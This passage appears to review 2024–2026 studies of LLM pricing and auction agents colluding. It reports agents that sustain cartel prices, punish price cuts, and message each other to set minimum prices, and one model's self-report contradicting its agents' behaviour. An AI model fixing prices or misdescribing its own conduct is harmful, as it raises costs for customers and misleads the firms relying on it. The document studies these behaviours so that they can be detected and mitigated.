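Calvano and colleagues pointed out that firms may keep prices high without a threat of punishment, because they have not noticed that cutting them would raise profits. Customers pay the same either way, but high prices are more stable when firms expect punishment for cutting them. If no rival would respond, the first firm to cut its price earns more and has no reason to raise it again.

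Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that most studies of collusion between LLM agents cannot tell these cases apart, because they measure only prices, quantities or profits. They cite "Shall We Team Up" among the studies that report high prices. Their own test adapts the forced price cuts that Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learning programs:

1. Two agents play a pricing game for a while. The researchers then save everything, including past prices and the agents' notes.
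2. They copy the saved market. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price by 10% for a single period.
3. Both versions continue with the same random seeds, so that they differ, as far as possible, only because of the cut.
4. The researchers compare the other firm's next price in the two versions and divide the difference by the size of the cut.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut lowers one firm's price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, its response is 1 per unit of the cut, which means it matched the cut in full.

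As in the 2024 game, even a firm that cares only about its current profit will partly follow a rival's price cut, here usually by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the cut. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than this and the cut is unprofitable for the rival. The test correctly identified agents that the researchers already knew would punish, including an LLM agent instructed to do so.

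Tran and Yu tested nine LLMs as pricing agents without training them for the task, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. The table shows how some of the models responded to a 10% cut. These agents used a prompt that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) wrote for *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a study of GPT-4 pricing agents.

| Agents | Average price (0 = competitive, 1 = cartel) | Rival's response per unit of the cut | Response of a firm maximising current profit |
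|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, told that only current profit counts | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.89 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The Qwen3-8B agents charged by far the highest prices and completely ignored the cut. They also earned less than they would have by competing, so their high prices were a mistake rather than collusion.

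GPT-5.2 matched the price cut in full, apparently for the sake of future profit. Tran and Yu rebuilt one session in which prices had settled near the cartel level, keeping the history and notes but telling the agents that only current profit counted. The response fell to 0.40, about what would be expected from a firm that ignored future profit.

Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. In another session, both firms stayed far above the cartel price and earned 39% less than under competition. Average profit across the eight sessions was 14% above the competitive level, which could be due to chance. The researchers also could not establish that the forced cuts lost money, so they based their conclusion about GPT-5.2 on the size of its response.

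Many of the other models seemed to follow fixed rules. Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which is like switching to another currency and should not affect a firm's strategy. Under their own prompt, this changed where the agents' prices fell between the competitive and cartel levels in six of seven cases. Phi-4 agents went from pricing close to the cartel level (0.85 on the table's scale) to pricing slightly below the competitive level (−0.09). A similar rule could have influenced the 2024 results, where silent agents settled near 7, a round number halfway between the competitive and cartel prices.

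A small model that Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning provides the clearest evidence that prices cannot show whether agents are colluding. They trained one version against a rival that always copied its last price, so it learned to keep its price high. They trained another against a rival that often undercut it, and it learned to match the cuts. Each version then played against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But in the first pair, neither firm responded when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut and the firm that cut first lost money, although this happened in only four of nine training runs.

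Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, or any pricing agents that could talk to each other. Their test could also miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. The GPT-4 agents of 2024 may therefore have enforced their high prices, but the high prices are not evidence that they did.

### What raises and lowers prices

Other studies confirm that LLM agents often charge more than the competitive price, whatever the reason. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods without talking, and compared two prompts that both asked for long-run profit. In the first, they also told agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they mentioned "risky or aggressive options" and told agents that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Prices were about halfway between the competitive and cartel levels with the second prompt,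 and higher with the first, sometimes above the cartel price.

Agents given the first prompt consistently said yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price usually sells more, so the second prompt did not tell the agents anything new about markets. Its wording seems to have changed what they focused on, much as the line about exploring prices did in the 2023 pricing study by Han and colleagues.

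Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affects what they do. They reset finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of a cartel's markup over cost, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. The effect was small, but this is better evidence than the quoted chat messages in the 2024 study because the researchers changed the text and measured the effect.

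Their evidence of punishment is weaker. They found that agents tended to follow their rival's previous price, which fits reward and punishment. But Tran and Yu found a stronger tendency to do this in gpt-oss-20b agents told to consider only current profit, which had no reason to punish.

The wording of the prompt had an effect in the same direction with another model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. Prices were lower overall than with GPT-4.

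The 2024 pricing game always had two identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and varied both the number of agents and how much they had in common. Two agents told to care about long-run profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. Three raised them by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. An extra rival usually lowers the competitive price used as the baseline, which helps explain the jump with three agents.

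Some differences between the two agents made collusion harder:

| Pair of agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on current profit | 10% |
| One with less access to market data | 7% |
| A patient LLM agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |

Enforcement helps explain the first two differences. The threat of a future price war does little to deter an agent that cares only about today's profit, and an agent that cannot see its rival's past prices may not notice cheating. A difference in model size did not have this effect; the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

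Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that mixing models from different companies did not reduce collusion on average. Each market had four agents running small, cheap models. When all four agents used the same company's model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel, Gemini agents captured 72%, and DeepSeek agents captured 24%. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above the cartel level and never settled.

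Gemini tended to raise prices in mixed markets, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took some of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, so prices can evidently stay high with very little enforcement.

Lee's results suggest that it is risky to rely on a larger number of sellers to protect customers. Four agents colluded only weakly in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but strongly in Lee's Claude and Gemini markets. In the 2024 study, Wu and colleagues excluded GPT-3.5 partly because its prices stayed disorderly, but Lee found disorder among newer models too.

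In Garra's experiments, warning agents in the prompt not to collude lowered prices a little, but not to the competitive level. Deducting the expected cost of antitrust damages from the agents' profits worked better, and adding a new competitor worked best. A firm also cannot rely on asking its model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into a cartel, it answered that it would not, although GPT-4 pricing agents had already charged near-cartel prices in the researchers' own experiments.

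### Agents that can talk

The strongest result in the 2024 study came from agents that discussed their prices, and the closest later evidence comes from auctions. Tran and Yu cite *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, as evidence that LLM agents coordinate in auctions. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment in detail.

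Each auction had three buyers and three sellers and lasted eight rounds. The prompt told agents to maximise their profit and described an optional messaging system, but did not suggest any use for it. All 13 models used the messages to coordinate prices. Sellers proposed minimum prices and urged each other not to undercut them, and some took turns to win the best trades. In a version where sellers could not message each other, some arranged prices with individual buyers instead.

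OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored how illegal the conduct looked on a scale up to 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These figures are rough because they depend only on o3's judgement, and o3 was also one of the models tested. The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour. It described the agent as purely an "execution algorithm" and excluded risk checks from its responsibilities, which could discourage it from considering the law.

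The messages are clear, though. In one game, a DeepSeek R1 agent proposed a minimum price of $110 for the first round because it "prevents undercutting". The agent had not yet seen any bids, so it cannot have learned from the auction that a cartel would help. Wu and colleagues argued that agents with prior knowledge of cooperation would use it from the start, and this agent did. GPT-4 was an older model in a different game, so the example does not show that GPT-4 agents had the same knowledge, but it makes that more plausible.

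Friendly messages do not always lead to cooperation. In a separate experiment, Tran and Yu let two Qwen3-8B agents exchange messages while trading an asset. Around 80% of the messages they analysed proposed acting together. Yet the agents traded more aggressively than competitors should, never threatened each other and did not respond when one of them deviated. A researcher relying on cooperative phrases, as in the 2024 study, could have mistaken this for successful collusion.

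### Cooperation that people want

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports the opposite problem, in which agents fail to cooperate even when told to. In its simulation, agents could help each other at no cost and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. They had nothing to gain from holding back, but o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

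Agents could do poorly because they will not help each other or because they do not know how to use the help they get. To tell these causes apart, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication and observed the other. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and some agents acted as if they were haggling. A small reward for sharing improved these models' results. Other models struggled with the task itself, and step-by-step rules for communicating roughly doubled their performance.

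CoopEval, another ICML 2026 project, covers the harder case in which agents can gain by being selfish. Emanuel Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes how six LLMs played games such as social dilemmas, where everyone does better if all cooperate but each player can gain by not cooperating. The project compared several rule changes meant to make cooperation in each agent's own interest. In its scoring, 0 means everyone acted selfishly and 1 means full cooperation.

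| Rule | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again | 0.587 |
| Reputation | New partners see an agent's past behaviour | 0.321 |
| Reputation with more history | They also see how its past partners behaved | 0.227 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.801 |

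In theory, each of these rules can support cooperation. Tewolde suggests that contracts worked best because they make the new incentives explicit, whereas agents have to interpret a reputation. Extra information about past partners made the scores worse. The ranking applies only to these versions of the rules, so a different reputation design might do better.

The same tools could also help a cartel. The theory behind CoopEval applies whenever some outcome is better for every player than the one selfish play would produce. The two firms in the 2024 pricing game meet this condition because both earn more at the cartel price than at the competitive one. The higher price hurts customers, but they are not players in the game, so the theory still applies. Tewolde and colleagues are now studying whether rules can support useful cooperation without making collusion easier.

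### Why the results differ from those of 2024

In 2024, GPT-4 agents cooperated without being told to. Some newer models have refused to help even when instructed. The studies differ in several ways, so any explanation for the different results is partly guesswork.

Payoffs explain some of the contrast. An agent in the guessing game could not earn more by breaking an agreement, whereas an agent in a one-shot social dilemma earns more by acting selfishly. The pricing game is closer to CoopEval's repeated games, in which newer models also cooperated fairly often. But payoffs cannot explain why o3 withheld help that would not have reduced its own payoff.

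Newer models may cooperate less than older ones. GPT-4o, the oldest CoopEval model that Tewolde mentions, was the only one that sometimes cooperated without a special rule. Tewolde also cites research in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. But reasoning cannot fully explain the decline, because recent models acted selfishly in CoopEval's one-off games even with reasoning mode off.

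The prompts make the contrast more surprising. Wu and colleagues told each pricing agent to maximise its own profit, whereas o3 was told to maximise the group's revenue and still did badly. In these cases, the goal in the prompt was a poor guide to whether agents would cooperate.

The communication rules could matter more. In the 2024 guessing game, the program gave every agent a turn to speak in each round of discussion, and the evacuation prompt invited agents to say which exit looked best. These arrangements resemble the step-by-step rules that helped weaker models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, so some of the cooperation that Wu and colleagues observed may have come from how they organised the conversation.
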